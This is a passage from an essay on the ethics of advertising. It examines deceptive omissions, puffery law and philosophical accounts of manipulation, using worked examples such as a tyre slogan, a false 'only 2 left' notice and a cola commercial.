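The American advertising industry argued more radically, as Preston and Richards reconstruct it, that some misunderstanding is natural and should not count against an advertiser. Its trade association funded a 1980 study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed television clips to 2,700 people in 12 shopping malls. Each person watched two thirty-second clips, taken from commercials, public announcements and ordinary programmes, and judged six statements about each clip true or false. They got 30 per cent of the answers wrong, so on the industry's argument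 only misunderstanding above that level should count. The tyre slogan falls below it and would therefore be acceptable by that standard.

Preston and Richards reply that miscomprehension differs from deceptiveness. People miscomprehend an advertisement when what they take from it differs from what it says, whereas an advertisement is deceptive when what they take from it differs from the facts about the product. If an advertisement calls a blue product green and viewers believe it, they have understood the advertisement but have a false belief about the product. The study could not detect such cases because it assumed that every advertisement was true. It also counted wrong answers in a true-or-false quiz as miscomprehension, though some were presumably guesses.

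This reply is less useful for the tyre slogan. The slogan is true, so the 15 per cent who misunderstood it also formed a false belief about the tyres. Attas's question about responsibility is more helpful here. Some people will misunderstand any sentence, but the tyre company could prevent most of this misunderstanding by adding a few words about load and air pressure. Adding them would cost the company almost nothing, and the mistake could kill someone, so the American result seems better for tyres. The European result would do little harm for a slogan about the softness of a towel.

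### Whether sellers owe the whole truth

The philosopher Burton Leiser thinks merchants can conceal the truth without lying, by not telling customers facts relevant to a purchase. He considers it "certainly unethical" not to tell customers that they are getting poor value for their money. His example is a salesman who charges two, three or four times what a product is worth and doesn't mention that a department store sells it for far less. Leiser also cites David Ogilvy, who admitted to being "continuously guilty" of suppressing the truth in his advertisements but thought it was too much to expect advertisers to describe their products' shortcomings.

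Tibor Machan argues in *Advertising: The Whole or Only Some of the Truth?*, which Vaidya reprints, that merchants must not lie, mislead or deceive, but have no general duty to help strangers find the best deal. He compares them to people looking for work, who do not list their rejected articles, and people on a first date, who do not list their faults. In his view, Leiser's demand would follow only if everyone's primary duty were to advance the interests of others. Machan thinks such strong altruism defeats itself, because if everybody had to sacrifice themselves for others, everybody would also have to refuse the help, and nobody would benefit.

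Machan also argues that other moral theories don't support Leiser. A utilitarian may favour sellers who compete for profit because competition makes society richer. A follower of Kant may think customers should take responsibility for their own choices, and that volunteering advice is meddling. Machan himself holds a form of egoism based on Aristotle, in which people should pursue their rational self-interest, which includes being honest.

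Machan's argument is strongest when a merchant doesn't mention a competitor's lower price. Suppose a stall beside a supermarket sells the same apples for half the price. The supermarket's notice doesn't mention the stall, and no shopper expects it to, so nobody forms a false belief from the silence. The FTC agrees with Machan this far, since it holds that not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. If a customer asks directly whether the apples are cheaper elsewhere, Machan would let the merchant smile and ask whether the customer really wants help taking business away. This reply is honest enough, mainly because it will lead any customer who hears it to check the stall.

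Hidden defects are a harder case for Machan, because "let the buyer beware" seems to permit a merchant to say nothing about a tyre he knows is defective if the customer doesn't ask. Machan argues in reply that some features of a product are essential and others incidental. On his view, selling something as a tyre means saying that it will work as one on ordinary roads, so keeping quiet about the defect amounts to stating a falsehood. The FTC similarly reasons that offering a product for sale implies it is fit for its purpose.

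However, the distinction between essential and incidental features isn't enough to identify misleading omissions. In a 1975 case about a car dealer, the FTC held that it can be misleading to sell a nearly new used car without revealing how its previous users treated it. The car still drives, so nothing essential is missing. But if the dealer asks close to the list price, some buyers will assume that nobody has used the car in a way that substantially reduces its value. Whether an omission is misleading therefore depends on what buyers reasonably take for granted. This will also matter in deciding whether a clothing company should disclose that AI generated the woman in its photograph.

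Machan himself appeals to reasonable expectations in places, and they explain his two cases better than egoism does. Buyers expect a new tyre to have no hidden defects, but they don't expect a supermarket to advertise its neighbour's prices. They would expect a financial adviser who says he has compared the whole market to mention a cheaper fund, so his silence about it would deceive them.

Leiser can still argue that staying silent is sometimes wrong even when it deceives nobody. This requires only the modest principle that people should warn others of a serious loss when they can easily do so, not Marx's altruism. Machan accepts something like this principle for emergencies. The European Union also requires more than honesty. When an advertisement describes a product and its price in enough detail for people to buy it, the company must make clear its identity, the product's main characteristics,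 the full price with taxes and delivery, and any right to cancel. The list does not include rivals' prices. So Leiser is right that an honest seller can leave buyers without facts they need, but his salesman's duty to mention the department store remains doubtful. The case for that duty would be strongest if the salesman knew the customer was confused or desperate.

### Why deception is wrong

The simplest account appeals to harm. The paper *An ethical analysis of deception in advertising* argues that deceptive advertising is objectionable on the weak assumption that harming others is wrong, other things being equal. Almost everybody accepts that assumption, and it plainly covers someone who relies on a useless cure. But Attas points out that a deceptive advertisement need not harm the consumer. A shopper who believes the false "only 2 left" may buy shoes that she wears happily for ten years.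 The FTC would still call her injured if she would otherwise have chosen differently, since it equates injury with materiality. But this objection concerns how she came to choose the shoes, which did her no harm.

Another account holds that deception is wrong because it interferes with choice. According to a lecture outline of John McCall's "Deceptive Advertising", deception makes free, reasoned choice impossible because it gets people to act on false beliefs. The Concise Encyclopedia of Business Ethics adds that deception is often wrong as a form of manipulation, which fails to respect customers as persons. This account explains how the happy shopper was wronged, since the site gave her false information while she was deciding whether to buy. But misreading a label would have damaged her choice just as much without wronging her, so defenders of this account have to stress that someone else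 caused her mistake. Attas rejects loss of autonomy as the basis for condemning deceptive advertising, along with harm to consumers and harm to competitors.

He looks instead at what would happen to society if it permitted the practice. The McCall outline similarly argues that if people had no more reason to expect truth than falsehood, it is not clear why they would talk to each other, and business would be impossible. Shoppers who learn that "only 2 left" is usually false will ignore it when it is true, and honest shops will lose a useful way of warning them. This is a good reason to have a law against deceptive advertising, but it is a weaker explanation of why this shopper has a complaint against this site, since one more false message does almost no damage to public trust.

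Trust can also explain her complaint more directly. On Carson's account, a speaker lies only if they implicitly or explicitly assure others that a statement is true. A site that prints a false stock level gives shoppers that assurance and breaks it, so it wrongs them much as someone wrongs a friend by breaking a promise, even if the friend comes to no harm. This seems the best explanation of why the happy shopper has a complaint. Harm is still needed to explain why a false claim about a cancer cure is so much worse than one about shoes.

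### Influence without a false belief

These tests cannot settle whether the cola company's film of dancing swimmers is acceptable. Hardly any viewers come to believe that cola will bring them friends, so there may be no false belief to object to. If the film is wrong, it must be for another reason.

Even plain facts can influence people in ways that need to be assessed separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Both figures are true, and each follows from the other. A surgeon who picks the first to get a patient to consent hasn't lied or hidden any facts, but some people would call this manipulation.

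The shoe site raises the same problem when only two pairs are left, no more are coming, and it tells shoppers so. The message is true and relevant, and a shopper who wants the shoes would probably be annoyed not to see it. But the site could also show it in flashing red, next to a countdown, just as she is about to close the page and think it over.

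## Exaggeration and brand image

Some advertising slogans seem unable to deceive anyone, because nobody buys the product for what they literally claim. This makes it puzzling that companies pay for them. A maker of women's underwear once promised that a woman in its Distinction Foundations would be "so beautiful that all other women want to kill her". Revlon told buyers that its Pongo Peach lipstick and nail colour came "from east of the sun". Old Charter bourbon used the slogan "The Final Step Up".

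Arrington, who collected the slogans, calls them puffery, meaning exaggerated, highly fanciful or suggestive claims about a product. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on. Arrington thinks puffery is more than bragging, because advertisers use motivational research to decide which symbols, such as those of security or power, will sell the product.

### Levitt's defence of embellishment

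Theodore Levitt defended exaggeration and fanciful association in advertising in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1970. As Arrington summarises his argument, people buy a car for transport, but also for the feelings of power and status it gives them. If advertisers had to delete every exaggeration and fanciful association, cosmetics companies would be selling just lotions and powders that change the colour and smell of the body. They would sell fewer of them, and Levitt thinks their customers would enjoy them less.

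Levitt then argues that people everywhere embellish the world around them. Poets do not describe things literally, and the clergy decorate temples as luxuriously as Detroit decorates a Cadillac. In his view, the poet, the priest and the advertiser all create illusions and symbols that "promise more than pure functionality". He concludes that since we admire the poem and the temple, "embellishment and distortion" are legitimate purposes of advertising too.

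Levitt is right that people buy more than function, and perfume would be hard to explain otherwise. But his argument supports embellishment much better than distortion. Worshippers can enjoy a gilded ceiling without believing anything false about it, and someone who wants hope from a face cream has not asked for false information about it. It also matters whether the buyer gets what the image offers. A Cadillac can give its owner status because the neighbours have seen the advertisements too. Pongo Peach may give its wearer hope for an evening, but Revlon can't supply the adventure that the image offers.

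Another weakness of the comparison with poetry is that a reader gets what a poem offers by reading it, whereas someone who enjoys a lipstick advertisement still has to buy the lipstick to get what the advertisement offers.

### Advertisements that people consume

The Chicago economists Becker and Murphy (1993) turned a similar idea into a formal theory. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* treats an advertisement and its product as complements, meaning that having more of one makes people want more of the other. Murphy gives the example of films and popcorn in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*. On this theory, the cola film of dancing swimmers changes nobody's tastes. People already had a taste for drinking cola with pleasant images in mind, and the company supplies the images. Because tastes stay the same, economists don't have to choose between a buyer's old and new tastes,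 as they do in Steedman's model.

In symbols, let a buyer's satisfaction *U* depend on the amount of the product, *x*, and the amount of advertising, *A*. The two are complements if

∂²*U*/∂*x*∂*A* > 0,

so that more advertising raises the benefit of one more unit of the product. This condition leaves open whether people like the advertising itself. Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if someone would have to pay them. They argue that the advertisements on radio and television tend to be bads, many of which work by arousing anxiety, envy or guilt. Broadcasters make up for this with programmes that people want to watch.

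A possible example is a deodorant commercial that makes a man worry about his smell. The figures below give his satisfaction in dollars, before he pays for anything.

| | Without deodorant | With deodorant | Benefit of deodorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has not seen the commercial | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| He has seen the commercial | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If deodorant costs $2, he buys it only after seeing the commercial. He ends up with 9 − 2 = 7, which is better than worrying without deodorant (6) but worse than never having seen the commercial (10). Under this theory, a sensible purchase can leave the buyer worse off than if the company had never advertised, even though the theory looks at first like a defence of image advertising.

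Becker and Murphy support the theory with a well-known psychological study, in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. We would expect this if owning the car makes its advertisements more enjoyable, but also if people who have just spent a lot of money want to hear that they chose well. Becker and Murphy also ask why economists should say that advertisements change tastes when they don't say this about horror films or opera tickets. The question is fair, but a theory in which people have a fixed taste for anything an advertiser might show them is very hard to refute.

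### Paying double for the same pill

Suppose a shopper pays $8 for a famous brand of ibuprofen when the box beside it costs $4 and contains the same drug in the same dose. Levitt could say that the extra $4 buys reassurance. Becker and Murphy could say that she consumes the pills together with the advertisements she remembers. Both would be right if she knows that the pills are identical and prefers a familiar packet when she has a headache, because she is then choosing to spend her own money on a real comfort.

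A shopper who pays $4 more for a brand-name drug may want the brand's image, or she may think the brand is stronger than a cheaper box of the same drug. If she thinks it is stronger, the extra $4 buys nothing that she wanted. Her receipt is the same either way, but a pharmacist could find out her reason by telling her that both boxes contain the same drug. She would still take the brand if she were paying for its image, but would put it back if she had only wanted a stronger drug.

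Levitt's case for distortion would be strongest if the customer's belief made the pills relieve her pain better. The pharmacist's honesty might then leave her with less relief. Even so, she would get the extra relief only as long as she did not ask an obvious question.

In another version, the brand's commercial shows a mother who regrets giving her child a cheap medicine. The shopper may know that the drugs are identical and still pay $4 to stop worrying. Like the man with the deodorant, she has no false belief to correct, so the pharmacist's information will not help her much.

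### Puffery in court

American courts developed the doctrine of puffery to decide which boasts a seller can be held legally responsible for. In a well-known example, *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Papa John's adopted the slogan in 1995 and spent more than $300 million building goodwill around it.

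Later advertisements said that Papa John's made its sauce from fresh tomatoes, while competitors used tomato paste. They also said that it made its dough with filtered water, while the "biggest chain" used "whatever comes out of the tap". Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. It did not dispute these claims, but argued that the differences did not affect the pizza. Its expert testified that people preferred fresh dough to frozen when asked, but could not tell them apart in taste tests. A jury found the slogan and the sauce and dough advertisements misleading. The trial court banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000.

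The Fifth Circuit reversed this judgment. It recognised at least two forms of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer "would be justified in relying" on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it expresses only an opinion. The slogan by itself was puffery, since nobody can measure "better", and a rival chain was already advertising the "Best Pizza Ever". But the sauce and dough advertisements gave "better" a definite meaning. Alongside them, the slogan implied that Papa John's made better pizza because of its tomatoes, dough and water, and the court accepted that this was misleading.

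Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the misleading message affected what people bought. Pizza Hut cited a 1998 survey by Papa John's, in which 48 per cent of respondents believed that the chain had better ingredients than its national competitors. The court replied that they might have formed this opinion by eating the pizza. That doubt about the cause is reasonable, but the survey still suggests that many people had a definite view on a question that the court considered a matter of taste.

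The word "justified" matters here because courts have made two different claims about boasts. One is that buyers *do not* rely on them, which a survey could disprove. The other is that buyers *should not* rely on them, which no survey could disprove because it is a claim about who is responsible for the mistake. The second claim is much easier to defend when buyers can check the product for themselves.

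Early courts assumed that buyers could check sellers' claims for themselves. Browne, Hale and Cosgrove's *Legal Tolerance Toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense* describes an English case of 1602 in which a buyer had trusted a seller's valuation of some property. The court called this the "plaintiff's folly" and gave him nothing. In 1889 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, applied the same rule to property that the buyer had not seen, even though the buyer's ability to check had been one of the main reasons for the rule. Judge Learned Hand later wrote that there is some talk "which no sensible man takes seriously".

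The doctrine also rewards sellers for being vague. Browne and colleagues describe a company that called its lamps "far brighter than any lamp ever before offered for home movies", which a court treated as puffery. When the company added "35,000 candle power and 10-hour life", the only part that would help someone choose a lamp, the court saw a possible claim for false advertising.

Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, proposes keeping the doctrine for a different reason. Judges have little evidence about which claims consumers disregard, but they are well qualified to say which claims are too difficult to assess in court. "Better Pizza" is a good example, since a trial of more than three weeks could hardly establish whose pizza was better. A successful puffery defence is therefore weak evidence that a claim was ethical, because the seller may know a boast is nonsense even when a court cannot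 test it.

### Whether buyers discount a boast

*Puffery on the Market* (2017) examines 233 federal decisions from 2009 to 2013 and concludes that courts had not adequately justified their presumption that investors ignore puffery. Evidence from consumers also casts doubt on this presumption. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer studied technical-sounding claims that seem important but mean little. According to *Consumers have mixed reactions to puffery in advertising* (2010), these claims raised product ratings among people who felt they knew less than average about the product. This is worrying because these people most need real information.

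The effect of a famous brand's slogan is hard to separate from that of its decades-old reputation. A University of Missouri study, *Does puffery sell? Evidence from Airbnb*, examined descriptions of holiday lets instead. The African Marketing Confederation reports that the study's results count against the idea that puffery is harmless fluff.

Another study looked at Flippa, a website where people sell online businesses and decide what to disclose. According to Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025), businesses with exaggerated listings sold sooner but at lower prices. The lower prices suggest that buyers were sceptical, as the courts assume, although sellers of weaker businesses may also exaggerate more. But experienced sellers used more puffery than beginners, presumably because they found it useful. Hype may attract attention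 even from people who don't believe it, who then negotiate with the seller.

A buyer can therefore discount a boast and still respond to it. Suppose people believe half of whatever a hotel claims. Two hotels each deserve 6 out of 10. The honest one claims 6 and gets credit for 3, while its rival claims 10 and gets credit for 5. Nobody has taken the boast literally, but it has drawn guests to the rival, which is no better. The honest hotel will soon be tempted to claim 10 as well.

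Some philosophers object to exaggeration in advertising even when it creates no false belief. *Bullshit Advertising* builds on an essay by Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from people who don't care whether what they say is true. McDonald's once told television viewers "You deserve a break today". Its executives presumably did not think this was false, but they had no interest in whether any particular viewer deserved a break.

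A case from Frankfurt's own discussion makes this objection look too strict. Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. The reply is absurd because Pascal was only saying that she felt wretched, and she did. A company can defend an exaggeration in the same way if it cares whether the conclusion people will draw is true. The underwear company would need to believe that its product was flattering, and Papa John's that its tomatoes improved the pizza.

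### Spurious associations and the cola film

The cola film contains no boast for viewers to discount. Most research on puffery has been about words, and in *Visual puffery in advertising*, Fetscherin and Toncar said they knew of no study of pictures and symbols used for the same purpose.

Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, offers an objection that applies even if no one believes a claim. She sees nothing wrong with liking a drink, without thinking about it, because it tastes good or comes in a pretty bottle. But an advertiser can feed "bad inputs" into this response, and one way she considers is by drawing spurious associations. In the cola film, friendship and the sea produce a warm feeling that viewers attribute to the cola. The bottle may be no better a reason for drinking cola, but it is at least part of what the customer buys, unlike friendship and the sea.

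A promise that nobody takes literally might still mislead people by creating what the philosopher Robert Noggle calls a "quasi-belief". Aylsworth explains in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that a quasi-belief can move people to act as a belief does, but they cannot find it by introspection and would not assert it. A viewer might laugh at the idea that cola brings friends and still reach for a cola when lonely. Aylsworth thinks advertising can create quasi-beliefs that conflict with what people really believe, while Cunningham thinks it generally does not. If Aylsworth is right, a survey of people's beliefs would not reveal that they had been misled in this way.

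A defender of brand image can dispute the theory that advertisements train people to link Coke with happiness, as Pavlov trained dogs to link a bell with food. *Ads Don't Work That Way*, an essay by Kevin Simler on Melting Asphalt, challenges this theory. The defender might say instead that images work because they are public. Everyone at a beach party has seen the advertisement, so a guest who brings cola can count on the others to connect it with having fun. The association was arbitrary when the company made the advertisement, but it is now a fact about how people see cola. This is a good argument for drinks that people share, but it is much weaker for someone who drinks cola alone and barely applies to ibuprofen.

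The defender can also argue, as Becker and Murphy might, that the drinker simply enjoys being reminded of the film. We could test this with the pharmacist's method by telling cola drinkers that the company hired the swimmers and that cola had nothing to do with their friendship. Most would probably not care and would keep drinking it. That would suggest that their liking for cola didn't depend on an ordinary false belief, but it wouldn't rule out a quasi-belief, which plain information may not change.

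The swimmers' friendship is probably a harmless association for most viewers. The association with their slim, athletic bodies is more serious if the cola is full of sugar, because the film then gives a false impression of what the drink does to the body, even though it makes no claim about this. Someone who drinks several bottles a day has good reason to care about that effect.

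## What makes an influence manipulative

The cola film may not give viewers any false beliefs, and "only 2 left" may be true even when it flashes red at someone who is about to close the page. If either is wrong, it is most likely because it manipulates people. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation means, and some now doubt that anyone can define it. According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the earliest English record of the word in this sense dates from 1828, and philosophical papers on its meaning began to appear only in the 1970s.

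### Bypassing reason

On the most popular definition, manipulators get around or damage other people's reason. Lawrence Stern, an early proponent whom Cohen quotes, described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if a hidden message could send viewers out for a Coke, as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a very strict standard, which excludes ordinary guilt trips and nagging. It also excludes the cola film, since viewers can remember it in the shop and still decide to buy water.

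A looser definition counts as manipulative any influence that works through something other than reasons. It covers the cola film, and the charity's photograph when it moves people to pity. But it also covers a lot of decent behaviour, such as Cohen's examples of smiling at a clerk and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. Cohen also notes that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order or a plea. Listeners tell which from the speaker's manner. Since manner isn't an argument, this definition would make all speech manipulative.

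In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) asks only whether an influence "sufficiently" engages people's capacity for reflective choice. By this test the smile isn't manipulative, but the test doesn't specify how much reflection is enough for choosing a drink. And if Barnhill is right that people may properly like a drink without thinking about it, the film's fault can't simply be that it fails to make them reflect.

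Someone can also manipulate a person without impairing their reasoning. Cohen repeats a story from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, and Jacques accepts them and kills himself. Jacques reasoned well throughout, but James still manipulated him. A milder commercial case would be a burglar-alarm company that sends accurate crime figures only to people it knows are anxious.

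### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. They explain that manipulators influence people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Some marketing fits this definition well. Cohen mentions that toothpaste contains titanium dioxide, a white material that does no cleaning. Manufacturers add it so that buyers will subconsciously believe that white paste makes teeth white. The false "only 2 left" fits too, because the shopper can't check the stock and doesn't know that the number hurrying her is invented. When the number is true, the site hides nothing. The charity hides nothing either, since anyone can tell that its photograph is meant to arouse pity.

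The cola film is a borderline case. Viewers know that the company wants them to buy cola, but a week later they may not realise that the bottle looks inviting because of the swimmers. They could easily work this out, though, by asking themselves why a drinks company films people swimming.

The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people often recognize it and give in anyway. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father wants her to save the money, so he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". Janice may understand exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. Some theorists therefore say that manipulators need only hide their intentions. But nagging can also be manipulative, and a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't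 hide the intention behind it.

Hidden influence can also be innocent. Barnhill compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before buyers come to view the house with a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window. In her view, only the homeowner manipulates people, although the smell presumably affects buyers and passers-by in much the same way. A better explanation is that the smell is good evidence of what the bakery sells but not of the house's condition.

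### Faulty beliefs and feelings

Research that Cohen cites casts doubt on the political theorist Robert Goodin's 1980 claim that manipulation is always deceptive. People in a queue for a photocopier are more likely to let someone go ahead if that person gives a reason, such as being in a rush. They are just as likely to do so if the person says "because I have to make some copies", which is true but only looks like a reason.

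Robert Noggle's 1996 definition covers such cases by extending trickery beyond false beliefs. He describes norms that govern our mental states and defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". A belief violates them if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something irrelevant to the choice.

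This definition doesn't condemn the charity's photograph just because it appeals to people's feelings. Noggle discusses someone who vividly describes the plight of starving children in Rwanda. Barnhill explains that Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counseling". It is meant to improve the listener's response, because a person who feels nothing about starving children has not fully grasped the facts. The charity's photograph does the same, as long as the pity it arouses is in proportion to the child's suffering.

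In Noggle's version, the ideals that count are the influencer's. A fundraiser who privately thinks pity is foolish would therefore be manipulating donors with a photograph that a sincere colleague could use innocently. This is a sensible judgment of the fundraiser, but it is odd that the same photograph would be manipulative or not depending on what the person using it thinks of pity. Other theorists avoid this oddity by asking whether the feeling is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

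The cola film does worse than the photograph, because warmth towards friends is not a fitting response to a soft drink. The film is therefore manipulative on this definition, though only mildly. By contrast, Sunstein's *Manipulation* discusses a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which the advertising man Don Draper sells Kodak's new slide projector through nostalgia, using pictures of his own once-happy family. Nostalgia is a fitting response to a machine for showing old family pictures.

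Barnhill's 2014 definition adds a condition about self-interest. Manipulation, on this definition, means directly influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that typically don't serve their interests or probably don't in the case at hand. To show why the condition is needed, Barnhill imagines an adviser telling President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will help him win re-election. Bush may then fall short of the ideals of a good president, but the adviser has appealed openly to something Bush wants. The cola film seems to meet the condition, because people probably don't typically benefit from liking products for unrelated images, even if a particular viewer is happy with the cola.

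Cohen gives a counterexample close to the charity's case. A beggar follows a family and waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop before asking the father for money. The father often gives to charity, wants to set his children an example, and would feel embarrassed to eat fine chocolates in front of a poor man. He gives, acting on his own values and with no false belief. Cohen concludes that the beggar has manipulated him without leading him astray. Noggle could reply that embarrassment influenced the father too much, but this is hard to defend if the father is still glad he gave a week later.

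Causing a false belief isn't always manipulative either. In another of Cohen's cases, a grumpy man at a street corner knows the way to the market but tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He lies, but he makes no use of the stranger's psychology. The same is true of a shop assistant who says that a size is sold out because he can't be bothered to check the stockroom. But the company behind the shoe site chose its lie for the effect scarcity has on people, so the lie manipulates shoppers as well as deceiving them.

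### Pressure

A kitchen salesman who sits on a couple's sofa for three hours can seem manipulative even if he doesn't trick them. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) would count him as manipulative because they define psychological manipulation more broadly than trickery, as influencing a person by "causing changes in mental processes other than those involved in understanding". Their definition also covers a doctor whose displeasure makes a patient take a drug. Barnhill objects that it would also cover asking someone on a date in a flirtatious way.

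The cola film puts no pressure on viewers, who lose nothing by ignoring it. The charity's readers may feel a little guilty as they turn the page, but much less than if a collector stood at their door holding the photograph. The source of the pressure matters with "only 2 left", because it comes from a real shortage if the message is true, but from the site itself if the message is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who link manipulation to pressure treat pressure as only one form of manipulation, so a liar who applies no pressure doesn't refute them. Pressure that isn't manipulative, such as having to decide before a shop closes at six, is a harder case. Joel Rudinow excluded such cases in a 1978 paper by requiring that the pressure play on a supposed weakness of the target. His final definition therefore counts an influence as manipulative if it either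 deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness.

### Sher's test for marketers

In *A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics* (2011), Shlomo Sher adapted this approach for marketers to apply to their own work. Sher considers a tactic manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining what the marketer believes is their normal way of making decisions. The tactic must do this either through deception or by "playing on a vulnerability" that the marketer believes this process has.

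Under this definition, whether an influence is manipulative depends only on the marketer's intentions and beliefs. A tactic can therefore be manipulative even if it sells nothing. A misleading stock message caused by a programmer's carelessness is not manipulative, but a deliberately false "only 2 left" message is, because it is deceptive. A true "only 2 left" message in plain grey text is not manipulative, but it would be if the designer added a flashing clock because she believed clocks make shoppers panic.

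Whether the cola film is manipulative depends on how the company thinks people normally choose drinks. The film is manipulative if the company believes they go by taste and price, and that scenes of friendship will distract lonely viewers from both. But if the company agrees with Levitt that people normally buy an image along with the product, it doesn't intend to undermine how they choose. This is a weakness in a test that marketers apply to themselves, because a low opinion of how customers decide can serve as an excuse.

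The charity's photograph would count as manipulative if the charity chose it believing that pity stops donors from asking how their money is spent. Using it might still be permissible. Sher holds that a manipulative tactic is impermissible unless sufficient "redemptive" moral considerations outweigh the objections to it, and saving children's lives is an obvious candidate.

### Manipulation as inducing mistakes

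Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why the two should count as the same kind of thing. Noggle proposed in 2025 that manipulators get people to make mistakes, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Mistake Account. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief or feeling, while someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia.

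The new account gives mostly the same results for the test advertisements as Noggle's earlier definition. But it also covers the couple on the sofa, who may sign knowing that they will regret it, and a countdown clock, if it hurries a shopper into buying shoes she had already decided she couldn't afford.

People who give in to pressure may not always be making a mistake. Barnhill imagines a couple arguing about a camping trip. One partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner agrees rather than disappoint them, which may well be the right decision at that point. Barnhill sets the case aside as manipulation of a situation rather than of a person, but shops can do the same thing. An assistant who hands a toy to a small child before telling the parent its price has manipulated the parent, even if paying is then the sensible way to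 avoid a scene.

### Indifference to reasons

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence. On his account, manipulators ultimately choose a method because it is effective, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk compares this indifference to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, in which the speaker doesn't care about the truth. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents the account as the "indifference view".

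On this view, manipulators can leave people with true beliefs. Shakespeare's Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Klenk argues that even if she had been, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. Suppose the shoe site tests several messages and keeps the one that sells the most shoes, which says that two pairs are left. Today that happens to be true, so the shopper has a true belief and a good reason to hurry. She can still complain that the site would have told her the same thing if the warehouse had been full.

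The site might answer that it has to display its stock somehow, so it may as well choose the way that sells best. Defenders of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, sometimes argue like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes.

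The problem with Klenk's account is that the supermarket's price notice may count as manipulative too. The supermarket displays the price because doing so sells apples, and it might display a cartoon instead if that sold more. Klenk could reply that the price sells apples by giving shoppers a reason to buy them, and that the supermarket knows this. But then whether the notice is manipulative depends on what the supermarket would have done if cartoons had worked better, which hardly matters to someone reading a true price. The account is more convincing as a criticism of the seller's attitude than of the advertisement.

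### Whether manipulation can be defined

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, held together by resemblances between cases. He lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. Two of them concern the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are:

- getting into the target's head
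- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- acting for one's own sake
- using the target as a pawn in a grand plan
- exerting influence where people have little reason to expect it

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen adds that we recognise manipulation when we see one person influencing another as if operating a machine.

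The false "only 2 left" message scores highly on this list, since the site lies for its own profit and exploits the fear of missing out. The cola company also acts for profit and appeals to feelings rather than reasons, but everybody expects this from a soft-drink commercial. The charity appeals to feelings too, but to benefit others. Expectations also help explain Barnhill's cookie example, because people expect to be tempted in a bakery but not in the kitchen of a home they are viewing.

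Cohen supports his view with two versions of a story about a party. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go. He truthfully tells her she would meet useful people there, while privately hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. In the second, David approaches Dina with the same advice and the same hope, knowing she is attracted to him, and Cohen thinks he manipulates her. Cohen is testing Gorin's definition, which doesn't mention who started the conversation, though this seems to matter. He concludes that we need some practical grasp of manipulation before we can apply a definition of it. The same difference exists between a shop assistant who answers a customer's question about coats and one who crosses the floor to flatter her into buying one.

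A cluster concept is less useful for moral argument because, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) argue in *Online manipulation*, if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there can't be one moral reason against all of them. They also warn that philosophers' intuitions about such stories may not be shared outside rich Western societies. But they don't think vagueness makes the concept useless, and they adapt a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who notes that nobody can say exactly what counts as a mountain, yet geologists study mountains and people climb them.

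### When manipulation is wrong, and why

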